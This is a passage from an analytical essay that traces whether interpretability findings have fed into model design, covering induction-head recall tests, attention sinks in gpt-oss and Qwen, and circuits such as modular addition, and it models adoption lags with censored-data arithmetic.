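The three perform almost equally on average prediction but very differently at finding information in a document. Arora and colleagues also proved that a model with a running state, whatever its update rule, can solve multi-query recall exactly only if that state grows in proportion to the length of the text. This limit gives designers a reason to keep some full attention layers, and the large models that later adopted these ideas have generally done so.

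### How the designs recall

Passing a recall test does not show that a model uses anything like an induction head. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined the internal mechanisms of small models they had trained on associative recall with 32 pairs per text. (Aryaman Arora led this work, and Simran Arora the two earlier papers; Potts, who defends interpretability's record of improvements, is also an author.) At their best sizes, attention gave the right answer 100% probability, Based 99%, Mamba 90%, DeltaNet (a form of linear attention) 85%, Hyena 30% and H3 under 2%.

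The team then corrupted the relevant key so that the model could no longer answer. Next, they restored the original internal activity at one position at a time. If restoring it at the value brings the answer back, the model had stored the key there, as an induction head requires. The answer did come back this way for attention and Based. Mamba recovered only when the team restored the activity at the final query, which suggested that it used a different method.

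Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution that blends a token with the three before it. Without this convolution, Mamba could not learn the task. Accuracy jumped when the convolution covered two tokens instead of one, just enough to include the previous token. The convolution associates each key with its neighbour and the state space part retrieves the result, so Mamba performs a kind of induction within one layer.

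According to Gu and Dao, H3's shift model is a standard local convolution under another name, and Mamba's block is a simplification of H3's. Mamba therefore has a counterpart to a part that H3's designers included to pass a recall test, and it needs that counterpart for recall. This is better evidence of actual influence than any acknowledgement.

### The 2023 prediction

The 2023 LessWrong post about H3 presented it as a real example of a harm that had until then been mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, or that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, but still saw the case as a serious argument against publishing most good interpretability research, while granting that secrecy would have major drawbacks. One commenter was not reassured by the lack of lasting capability gains, arguing that interpretability had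 produced just as few lasting gains in alignment.

The prediction was right in a narrow sense. In 2025 Arora and colleagues still described transformers with full attention as dominant, and H3 and Hyena layers were not widely adopted in large language models. However, Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model released in 2025, uses an architecture descended from Hyena.

The broader family has done better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 language models combine attention with layers from Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and a modified form of full attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, released that October, uses the same ratio with a refined version of Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba kept Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5, including a 397-billion-parameter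 model released in February 2026.

Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention with a better way of updating its memory. The memory is a matrix S that stores values under keys, and reading it with a query returns the values whose keys match. Plain linear attention only ever adds to S, so old entries pile up and interfere. Gated DeltaNet updates it by

Sₜ = αₜ·Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and each key has length one. The bracket erases some or all of what the memory held under the key kₜ, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The model computes βₜ, which sets how completely it replaces the old entry, and αₜ, which fades the whole memory, from the current token. Kimi's version can fade different parts of the memory at different rates.

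MiniMax built linear attention into its large models in early 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October, because the hybrid models had fallen short on complex multi-step reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architecture of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use anything similar to linear attention.

The forecast was therefore accurate about H3 itself but less accurate about the line of research. In 2023, Chan could fairly say that advances credited to interpretability had not persisted as models grew. That claim is harder to defend now, unless interpretability contributed nothing to these later layers.

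Their designers give some support to that denial. The Kimi Linear report tests its new layer on multi-query associative recall, so recall tests remained part of the design process. The paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, in December 2024, also relies on retrieval tests. Alibaba said it chose Gated DeltaNet because it was better at in-context learning than Mamba-2 or sliding-window attention. But none of these three sources presents its design as a product of research on induction heads. Someone who started from Qwen3-Next and read only Alibaba's announcement would see no sign of an interpretability finding.

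### Would it have happened anyway?

Associative recall is much older than the induction head. *Zoology* traces it to work on associative memory from 1969 and 1982. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a test in which a network sees a list of items, then one of them again, and must produce the item that came next. This is the same [A][B] … [A] → [B] pattern that the paper by Olsson and colleagues described eight years later. A network with an external memory learned the task within about 30,000 training episodes, while a standard recurrent network had not mastered it after a million. For its own recall task, H3 cites *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), which tested whether a recurrent network with a fast associative memory could retrieve values by their keys.

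The mechanisms also came from other sources. In an interview, Arize AI's *Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) and Language Modeling with State Space Models*, Dao traced H3's multiplications to the gates in older recurrent networks and mentioned researchers at Google who were then finding the same trick useful. Fu said the reason for the recall test was money, because two graduate students could not afford to train a large model for every idea, and a toy task ran in minutes. Neither mentioned induction heads. Gu and Dao prove that the gates of classic recurrent networks are a special case of Mamba's selection mechanism.

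The parts that lasted longest are the hardest to credit to interpretability. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed the delta rule for linear attention in February 2021 and tested it on an artificial retrieval task, ten months before Anthropic's researchers first described induction heads. A similar short convolution also appeared earlier, in Primer, a transformer variant that a Google team found by automated search and published in September 2021. Applying the convolution to queries, keys and values was one of Primer's two main improvements. It gives each key some information about its neighbours, and the search found it without anyone explaining why that helps. Olah had this kind of competition in mind when he doubted that understanding would soon outpace automated search.

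Interpretability's one distinct contribution was evidence that recall is central to how language models use context. Designers had many toy tasks to choose from, and this evidence gave them a reason to trust a recall task that they could run in minutes. Good designs most likely arrived somewhat sooner as a result. A gain of months seems more plausible than years, because many people were already working on recall and gating, but nobody can measure it.

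### Credits, real and inflated

An acknowledgement can easily overstate how much a paper relied on earlier research. The LessWrong post quoted a statement that Hyena "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers. The acknowledgements in the April 2023 version of the Hyena paper thank colleagues, computing companies and funders, but contain no such sentence. The body of the paper does rely on interpretability research for its choice of tasks, so the credit has a real basis, but "would not have been possible" implies a greater reliance than that.

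The simple probability model treated a credit as either true or false, but this one falls between the two. Researchers did use the finding, so the credit is accurate about inspiration, and the small models did improve. But the credit is weak evidence that the improvement would not have happened without the finding. Counting the papers that give such credit does not strengthen that evidence much, because the papers are not independent. Christopher Ré's group at Stanford had a part in H3, Hyena, *Zoology* and Based, and Tri Dao is an author of H3, Hyena and Mamba, so four or five credits may largely reflect one group's decision to use one test.

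The case is more informative about detection. The first credit to the paper by Olsson and colleagues appeared nine months after it, in public and with code, so d must be high for academic uses like this one. A related layer reached Qwen3-Next another two years and nine months later. A survey of large released models in 2023 would have found no uptake, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that none would follow.

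Credit to the original research also weakens with each generation of designs. H3 named induction heads as an inspiration, Mamba named a task after them, and Kimi Linear used a recall test two steps removed from them. If each generation had a 60% chance of repeating the credit, only 22% of designs would still include it after three generations. Outsiders can trace this chain because academics published every early step and the companies at the end described their architectures and released the weights. If the last step had happened inside a company that did neither, the public record would have ended with a few small academic models, and the 2023 forecast would look entirely correct.

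## Attention sinks and OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI rarely discloses how it builds its models, but in August 2025 it released two that anyone could download. Their attention heads contain a small addition that closely resembles ideas outsiders had published in 2023 about attention sinks, the tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. The release allows an unusual comparison between a published finding about models' internals and a design choice by a company that trains the most capable AI models.

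### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head gives a score to every token it can see. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The denominator is the sum of all the weights' numerators, so the weights always add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so lowering every score by 10 leaves the weights unchanged. Low scores therefore can't reduce the total weight when none of the tokens is relevant. If a head gives n tokens the same very low score, each still receives a weight of 1/n, and the head adds the average of n irrelevant values to the current token's vector.

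Attention heads often have nothing useful to attend to. For example, an induction head has nothing to copy when the current token has not appeared before. During training, models learn to put the unwanted attention weight on a few tokens where it does little harm. In language models these are usually the first tokens of the text, the only ones that nearly all other tokens can attend to.

Guangxuan Xiao came across this behaviour as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, and describes it in *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 blog post from MIT HAN Lab. Xiao's assignment was to make a chatbot handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. A transformer stores more keys and values as a conversation grows, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones.

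Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a paper first posted in September 2023, reported what happened when they tried this. They ran Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens and stored 1,024 tokens at a time:

| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
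| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model was useless without the first four tokens. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the original words, so their position mattered rather than their meaning. The team's plots of attention weights in the smaller Llama-2-7B showed that heads above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. Discarding such a token removes much of the softmax denominator. If the token held 80% of a head's weight, every other weight becomes five times as large, and the head adds a lot of information from tokens it had given little weight.

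Dropping the first four tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.6 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.1 to 17.9. The team's fix, StreamingLLM, keeps those four tokens permanently and lets the rest of the window slide. With it, models ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than with the only workable alternative, which recomputed the window for every new token. StreamingLLM does not help a model remember text that has dropped out of the window.

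### Off-by-one attention and a small training test

Two months before that paper, the programmer Evan Miller had proposed changing the formula itself. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, was concerned with quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A few enormous values inside transformers make this difficult. Researchers at Qualcomm had traced them to softmax and to heads that were trying to do nothing. Miller's remedy was to add 1 to the denominator:

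wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

If every score is very low, all the weights now approach zero and the head adds almost nothing. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score is always 0 and whose value is a vector of zeros. Miller ran no experiments but claimed to be 99.44% sure that the change would fix the outliers.

Xiao and colleagues did test it, though for streaming and not for quantization. They trained three models of 160 million parameters from scratch: one with ordinary softmax, one with Miller's formula, and one with a learned "sink token" at the start of every training text. Then they measured perplexity while keeping different numbers of initial tokens:

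| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.9 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| Off-by-one | 29,214 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The model with the sink token needed only that token. The off-by-one model still relied on the first few tokens of the text and did far worse than the ordinary model without them. Miller's formula had therefore not removed the sinks. On seven standard benchmarks, the sink token raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 37.8%, which is too small a difference to mean much. Xiao and colleagues recommended that developers train future models with a sink token, but they showed only that it made streaming simpler and did no harm, not that it made a model more capable in ordinary use.

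### The change in gpt-oss

OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, take Miller's formula and replace the 1 with a number that each head learns during training:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Here b is the learned bias. When b = 0, this is Miller's formula, and when b is very negative, it is close to ordinary softmax. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens. In the first case, none of them is relevant and each scores −4. In the second, one is relevant and scores 4, while the other two score −4.

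| Formula | Total weight when nothing is relevant | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Off-by-one (b = 0) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Learned bias, b = 2 | 0.007 | 0.88 |
| Learned bias, b = −2 | 0.29 | 0.997 |

A higher b reduces the head's output when no token is relevant, but it also weakens the head's response when one is. Training sets this balance separately for each head. The fixed 1 in Miller's formula also loses its effect in long texts. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens each score −4, their exponentials add up to 18.3, and they still receive 95% of the weight under Miller's formula, compared with less than 2% when b = 7.

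According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every layer has 64 heads, so the larger model's 36 layers contain 2,304 of these biases among about 117 billion parameters. In half of the layers, heads can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The start of the text soon falls outside that window, as it did in Xiao's experiment, and a built-in sink gives the heads another place to put unneeded attention weight. OpenAI may have added the biases for this reason, but in the card it says only that the bias lets a head attend to none of the tokens.

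OpenAI's account of the architecture doesn't compare the models with and without the bias, so we don't know how much it helped. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the bias made the models easier to compress to about four bits per weight. That compression allows the larger model to run on a single graphics processor, so the bias would matter a good deal if the lab is right. But the outliers that worried Miller arise largely in activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, whereas OpenAI describes compressing stored weights.

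The best public evidence suggests the effect was small. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss while designing a less compute-intensive form of attention for MiniMax's models. They found no clear or consistent improvement and left it out. Their model had sinks anyway. Nearly every query selected the same early block of text, and the engineers had to design their software to handle the resulting bottleneck. One company's test with a different design can't show how much the learned sink helped OpenAI, but it makes a large counterfactual contribution less likely.

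### Two descriptions of the same credit

The card describes the bias as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites Miller and the StreamingLLM paper. The MIT HAN Lab post goes further, describing the bias as a design choice that the card "explicitly attributes to our StreamingLLM work".

The card's wording shows only that by August 2025 somebody at OpenAI knew both sources and thought the designs were similar. The engineers may have adapted the sink token from the StreamingLLM paper. They may equally have started from Miller's post, or found the trick themselves and looked up the precedents when they wrote the card. Mathematically, their design is closer to Miller's. Xiao's sink token has its own key and value vectors, so it can attract some queries more than others, while OpenAI's bias is the same for every query and has no value vector. The post itself describes this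 difference, under a heading that calls the designs two paths to the same solution.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning writer with no connection to OpenAI, went through the released code within days and reported in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that it calls the biases "sinks". Xiao coined that term for these tokens, by analogy with sinks in graph theory. The name suggests that the people who wrote the code knew of the StreamingLLM paper, although someone could have chosen the name while preparing the release. OpenAI also uses the phrase "residual stream", which is common in interpretability writing, without citing a source.

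Later papers can exaggerate a credit further. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says that gpt-oss incorporated off-by-one attention and cites OpenAI as reporting that this improved training stability. The architecture section of OpenAI's model card mentions no such improvement. Hyena's designers themselves overstated the influence of earlier research on their work, whereas here the stronger claims come from the credited researcher and from third parties, who may have no more information than anyone else. A tally of interpretability's uses should record that OpenAI knew of the finding and shipped a matching design, but leave open whether the finding led to the design.

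### What the release revealed

Before August 2025, someone looking for evidence that OpenAI used anything like an attention sink would have found none. They could have concluded almost nothing from this, because OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In the probability argument, this means the probability of detecting such an architectural detail was close to zero, then rose to nearly one on the day of the release. The bias would have been visible in the code and weights even if OpenAI had left it out of the model card.

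Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company adopted the bias. The models' training data run to June 2024, so they finished training after that, but OpenAI could have tried the bias earlier in a model it never released. Its use became public 23 months after the StreamingLLM paper. The actual lag could have been much shorter, and there was none if OpenAI's engineers had the idea first.

The release also does not show whether OpenAI's closed models use the device. OpenAI describes gpt-oss as building on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and sharing some later training methods with o3, but that does not establish that the closed models have the same attention design. It would be a little odd for a company to develop a change like this only for models it gives away, so the release makes it more likely that OpenAI has at least tested the change elsewhere. But a company that wants to protect its secrets has reason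 to build an open model from techniques its competitors already know, and attention sinks were common knowledge by 2025. If OpenAI chose its components this way, gpt-oss is a biased sample of the techniques the company uses and provides only weak evidence about the more valuable ones.

The adoption of StreamingLLM itself was public. Intel added it to its software for running language models in October 2023. Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used open library of models, followed in December, and Nvidia in January 2024. These companies publish such software so that others will use it, and they gain by naming a well-known method. Adding StreamingLLM also made existing models cheaper to run on long inputs, which is a capability gain in the sense used here. Someone who looked only at these cases would conclude that uptake is fast and easy to see, which was far from true at OpenAI.

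### Qwen's gate

Alibaba's Qwen team published a more thorough answer to the same problem in May 2025. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left softmax alone and multiplied the head's output by a gate:

output = attention(Q, K, V) × σ(XW)

X holds the current tokens' vectors, W is a learned matrix, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head has nothing to contribute, its softmax weights must still sum to 1, but a gate near 0 reduces its output to almost nothing. Unlike OpenAI's bias, the gate depends on the current token.

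The team compared about 30 variants, mostly on a model with 15 billion parameters. The best one cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The gate also prevented training failures. In one comparison, a high learning rate made the ordinary model diverge, while the gated model trained normally and did better than before.

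The gains were most striking on long texts. On RULER, a test of long-context skills, the team's smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter models were almost level at 32,000 tokens, with 79.5% for the ordinary model and 79.8% for the gated one. After the team extended both models to handle 128,000 tokens, the ordinary one scored 31.7% and the gated one 58.8%. So the sinks did little harm at lengths the model had trained on, but they hurt performance when engineers altered its positional encoding to handle longer texts.

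The team's own comparisons suggest that most of the improvement in perplexity did not come from removing attention sinks. A gate on the values, applied before the head combines them, achieved more than three quarters of that improvement and still left about 30% of attention on the first token. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, achieved about two thirds. The researchers attribute both gains to a non-linear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise collapse into one. Someone could reach that idea from the mathematics of the layer without having heard of attention sinks.

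The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* confirms that this gate is the change Qwen3-Next makes to full attention. According to Raschka's entry on *gated attention*, the model has 48 layers, so 12 of them have the gate. The model came out four months after the paper. The uptake was easy to detect because the same company did the research, built the model and wanted credit for both.

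The Qualcomm researchers whose analysis inspired Miller had proposed gating attention before 2025, and Miller advised readers to ignore the proposal because it would add millions of parameters. Qwen's smallest version of the output gate added 1.6 million parameters to a 15-billion-parameter model and kept most of the benefit.

### Engineering first, circuits later

Xiao's post says the research began as "a practical engineering problem". The explanation of sinks in terms of circuits came afterwards. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies and found the same order across the field. Researchers began exploiting sinks in 2023, turned to their internal causes in 2024, and began systematic work on removing them in 2025.

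A detailed circuit for attention sinks appeared only in April 2026, eight months after gpt-oss, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). In the smallest GPT-2, tokens put 56% of their attention on the first position on average. Erasing the first token's identity left this share unchanged, but replacing the token's positional encoding with that of the second token cut the share to 2%. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel traced the sink to three parts working together: the first layer's processing of the positional encoding, a fixed bias that each head adds to its queries, and a few large entries in the matrices that compute the keys. Disabling any one of these weakened the sink.

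But other models form sinks even though they lack at least one of these parts, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks must arise from different circuits in different architectures. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) likewise suggests that sinks that look the same may come from different computations. A developer who had waited for the GPT-2 circuit would have learned little about how to fix another model, whereas the general observation about softmax applied to nearly all of these models.

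Even Qwen's gate went into a large model before anyone could fully explain why it works. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, called the original explanation "largely phenomenological". They showed that the gate weakens the patterns that sinks create more than it weakens other patterns in a head's output.

The definition of interpretability is disputed, and this case counts against the claim that interpretability has not advanced capabilities only under some definitions. If the word means the search for circuits, as Hendrycks and Hiscott use it, the case changes nothing, because the designs came first. If it means explaining a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations, the StreamingLLM paper qualifies. The team inspected attention weights and swapped in line breaks to test whether meaning or position explained the pattern. A frontier laboratory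 then shipped a closely related design, although the paper's influence is unproven and the benefit unmeasured. Miller argued from a formula, so the post qualifies only through the Qualcomm analysis behind it. Under Potts's broad definition, Qwen's experiments also count, and they come with measured gains in a large released model. Someone defending the claim would then have to argue that the gains were not major, or that most of them did not come from studying sinks.

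Xiao, Miller and the Qwen team were all trying to make models cheaper or better, whereas a capability spillover comes from research done for some other reason. Their success is therefore poor evidence about what safety research tends to cause. It is much better evidence about whether outsiders can detect uptake, because what a company discloses about its architecture need not depend on why others did the original research. OpenAI's silence before August 2025 would have looked the same if the idea had come from a safety team studying circuits.

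## Modular addition and indirect objects: circuits with no known use

Two of the most detailed known circuits are one that performs modular addition in a tiny network and one that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The teams that found them wanted to understand and predict how AI systems behave, so these circuits represent safety research better than the engineering work on attention sinks does. No company is publicly known to have used either one to build a better model. They may have no such use, or about four years may have been too short for one to appear.

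### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump known as grokking.

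The network had learned to add by turning around a circle, much as people add hours on a clock face:

1. It converts each number a into a point on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 113 to a gives k full turns and ends at the same point, so the remainder takes care of itself.
2. It combines the two points with a school identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
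3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the results.

The last step matters because a single circle separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network the team studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

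Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in one of the five frequencies. When the team replaced these neurons' activity with the formula's values, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, whereas removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%.

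It also explained the timing of the jump in accuracy on unseen pairs. The circuit formed gradually, well before the jump, which came when a training penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

### Picking the right name

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

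Some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. Induction heads help with this, although they were known for a different function. A second group of heads carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention from "name mover" heads to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signal one head sent along one route with the signal it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that route mattered.

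The circuit passed some tests and failed the hardest one. When the team fixed every head outside it at an average value, the circuit retained 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. But disabling all the name movers reduced that preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. When the team removed the same randomly chosen heads from the circuit and the full model, the two behaved alike. A deliberate search, however, found combinations of heads whose removal made them differ greatly, so the circuit was missing something that the model could use when those heads were gone.

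The explanation did yield a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

### The case for a true null

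Neither paper proposes a new component or a better way to train, and it is hard to say what a developer should do differently after reading either one. GPT-2 small already picked the right name almost every time, and sums modulo 113 don't require a language model.

The details also transfer poorly. The modular addition network breaks numbers into waves, using what is called a Fourier transform. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied how networks learn related mathematical operations, calls Fourier transforms elegant but "specific to the modular addition task". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that different training settings could produce different circuits even for the same sum. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that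 some of the heads that most affected the answer did not behave like the smaller model's name movers. Interpretability researchers have continued to use the indirect-object task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to test a new analysis of GPT-2 small.

Another researcher wrote that Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking had some chance of improving capabilities in the long run. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, since it concerned toy models far from the state of the art. He expected any path to advances to be indirect and diffuse. For instance, the work might advance the general science of deep learning, or draw more people into interpretability, some of whose work would then help capabilities. He thought such effects extremely hard to model. The other researcher suggested that people might build on the result to change how they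 train models, so that the models learn faster, but agreed that the work helped alignment more than capabilities.

I find Nanda's view plausible, but the lack of known uses can do little to confirm it. A diffuse effect leaves no component to find in released weights and perhaps no citation, so we are least likely to detect the kind of effect that Nanda considered most likely.

Almost all the reassurance about these two circuits comes from the papers' subject matter, which was clear before anyone looked for uses. We therefore learn little about discoveries with obvious engineering uses by adding these circuits to a list of findings with no known use.

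### Hyena's credit

Designers of a language model first credited the modular-addition paper within about two months of its release. In a March 2023 blog post, Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible" without research on how transformers work. They named three papers: the one on induction heads, the one that first reported grokking, and the modular-addition paper by Nanda and colleagues.

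The Hyena paper by Poli and colleagues cites the first two as groundwork for its test tasks but does not cite the modular-addition paper. A large influence is also unlikely because the Hyena paper appeared only about a month after the modular-addition paper. Some influence is still possible, since an earlier analysis by Nanda and Tom Lieberum was already public in 2022 and Wang and colleagues cited it.

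The designs share some vocabulary, which could mislead anyone looking for signs of uptake. Hyena uses Fourier transforms, but only to compute convolutions quickly. It generates the convolution's weights with sine functions, an idea its designers credit to other research. They also test it on addition, but of ordinary multi-digit numbers, and they describe this as a basic capability check. The blog post is good evidence that the team had read and admired the paper, but weak evidence that they used it.

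### Number embeddings built from waves

A better candidate appeared in February 2025, two years and one month after the modular-addition paper, and its link to that paper runs through a second interpretability study. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after training it further on sums. When the model adds 15 and 93, some components favour all numbers near 108, while others favour numbers with the right remainder, such as even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Only 108 scores highly with both. Zhou and colleagues noted that the wave patterns behind the remainders agreed with what Nanda and colleagues had found in their one-layer network.

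This study did contain a design lesson, which is that much of the model's skill apparently depended on how it represented numbers before it did any arithmetic. The same network trained on sums from scratch developed no such remainder patterns and was less accurate. When the team gave it the token embeddings of a pre-trained model (the vectors that represent each token at the input), it reached perfect accuracy on the test set.

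The same group then built the representation by hand. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced each number x with a single token and encoded every digit position with two values:

cos(2πx/10ⁱ) and sin(2πx/10ⁱ)

For the number 18, i = 1 encodes the remainder after division by 10, which is 8, and i = 2 encodes the remainder after division by 100, which is 18. Most existing models split long numbers into several tokens and have to piece the value together. In one set of comparisons, the methods scored as follows:

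| Representation | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary multi-digit tokens | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |

FoNE needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, while the two ordinary methods needed 409,600. Zhou and colleagues reported in the abstract for a 2026 conference that a 38-million-parameter model using FoNE also beat a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

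By the definitions used so far, this is real uptake in a small model, and the authors say that interpretability inspired their method. It is less clear how much the original circuit contributed, because FoNE draws mainly on the 2024 study and cites Nanda and colleagues only among related work. FoNE also kept little of what the researchers had found inside models. Pre-trained models tend to use waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but FoNE did equally well using only powers of 10 as periods.

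The general idea was also available outside interpretability. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses very similar waves to encode prices for a recommendation system, and credits two 2020 papers from outside the field, one of which FoNE also cites. Someone could well have tried waves for arithmetic without studying the internals of a language model.

FoNE may not help a leading model much. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) showed why it suits addition better than multiplication. To encode x + y, a network only has to rotate each component of x by the matching component of y, with no carrying. Multiplication is harder because each component of the product depends on many components of both numbers. The paper proposed using a number's binary digits instead. It also tested eight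 leading models and found that they could already do addition, where FoNE is strongest, almost perfectly, while harder calculations could take them 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning.

Large models also learn something similar unaided. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like patterns for whole numbers up to 999 in most of the models it surveyed. But these patterns are weaker evidence of skill than they look. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in several architectures and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, and showed that a model can have them without separating numbers by remainder in a usable way.

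Researchers still experiment with the idea. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a model that encodes numbers with waves whose periods are powers of ten, from a thousandth to a trillion. No developer of a leading model is known to have adopted anything like it. A search for uses of the modular-addition circuit in January 2025 would have found little beyond Hyena's blog post.

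### How long a finding can wait

The adoption lag is the time between a finding's publication and its use. For a finding that nobody has used, we know only that its lag, if it has one, is longer than the time since publication. Statisticians call such data censored. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

In the simplest model, a finding that will eventually be used is equally likely to be taken up in any year, however old it is. If the mean lag is L years, the share of eventual uses that have happened after t years is

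1 − exp(−t/L)

| Mean lag | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 86% | 99% |
| 7 years | 35% | 44% | 76% |
| 20 years | 14% | 18% | 39% |

Both circuits are now about four years old. Suppose a finding had a 20% chance of eventually being used, and outsiders noticed every use immediately. Four years without an observed use would lower that chance to 3% if the mean lag before use is two years, but only to 12% if it is seven years and 17% if it is twenty. If some uses were kept secret, the absence of observed uses would be even weaker evidence.

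The longer figures have empirical support. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed 76 large American firms about new products and processes that depended on recent academic work, and found an average lag of about seven years from the research to the first commercial introduction. *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) estimated a lag of roughly 20 years before academic science affected an industry's productivity. Adams's figure is longer partly because an innovation has to spread before it shows up in productivity statistics.

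Mansfield counted only research from the previous 15 years, so the average excluded slower cases. Any list of known uses has this problem, which is severe when the field is young. If many findings were all published four years ago and the true mean lag is two years, the uses seen so far would have an average lag of 1.4 years. With a true mean of seven years, the observed average would be 1.8 years, and with twenty, it would be 1.9. A tenfold increase in the true lag therefore raises the observed average by only about half a year. H3 credited the induction heads paper after nine months, and Qwen's gate reached a large model after four months, but such fast examples would appear first even if most uses took decades.

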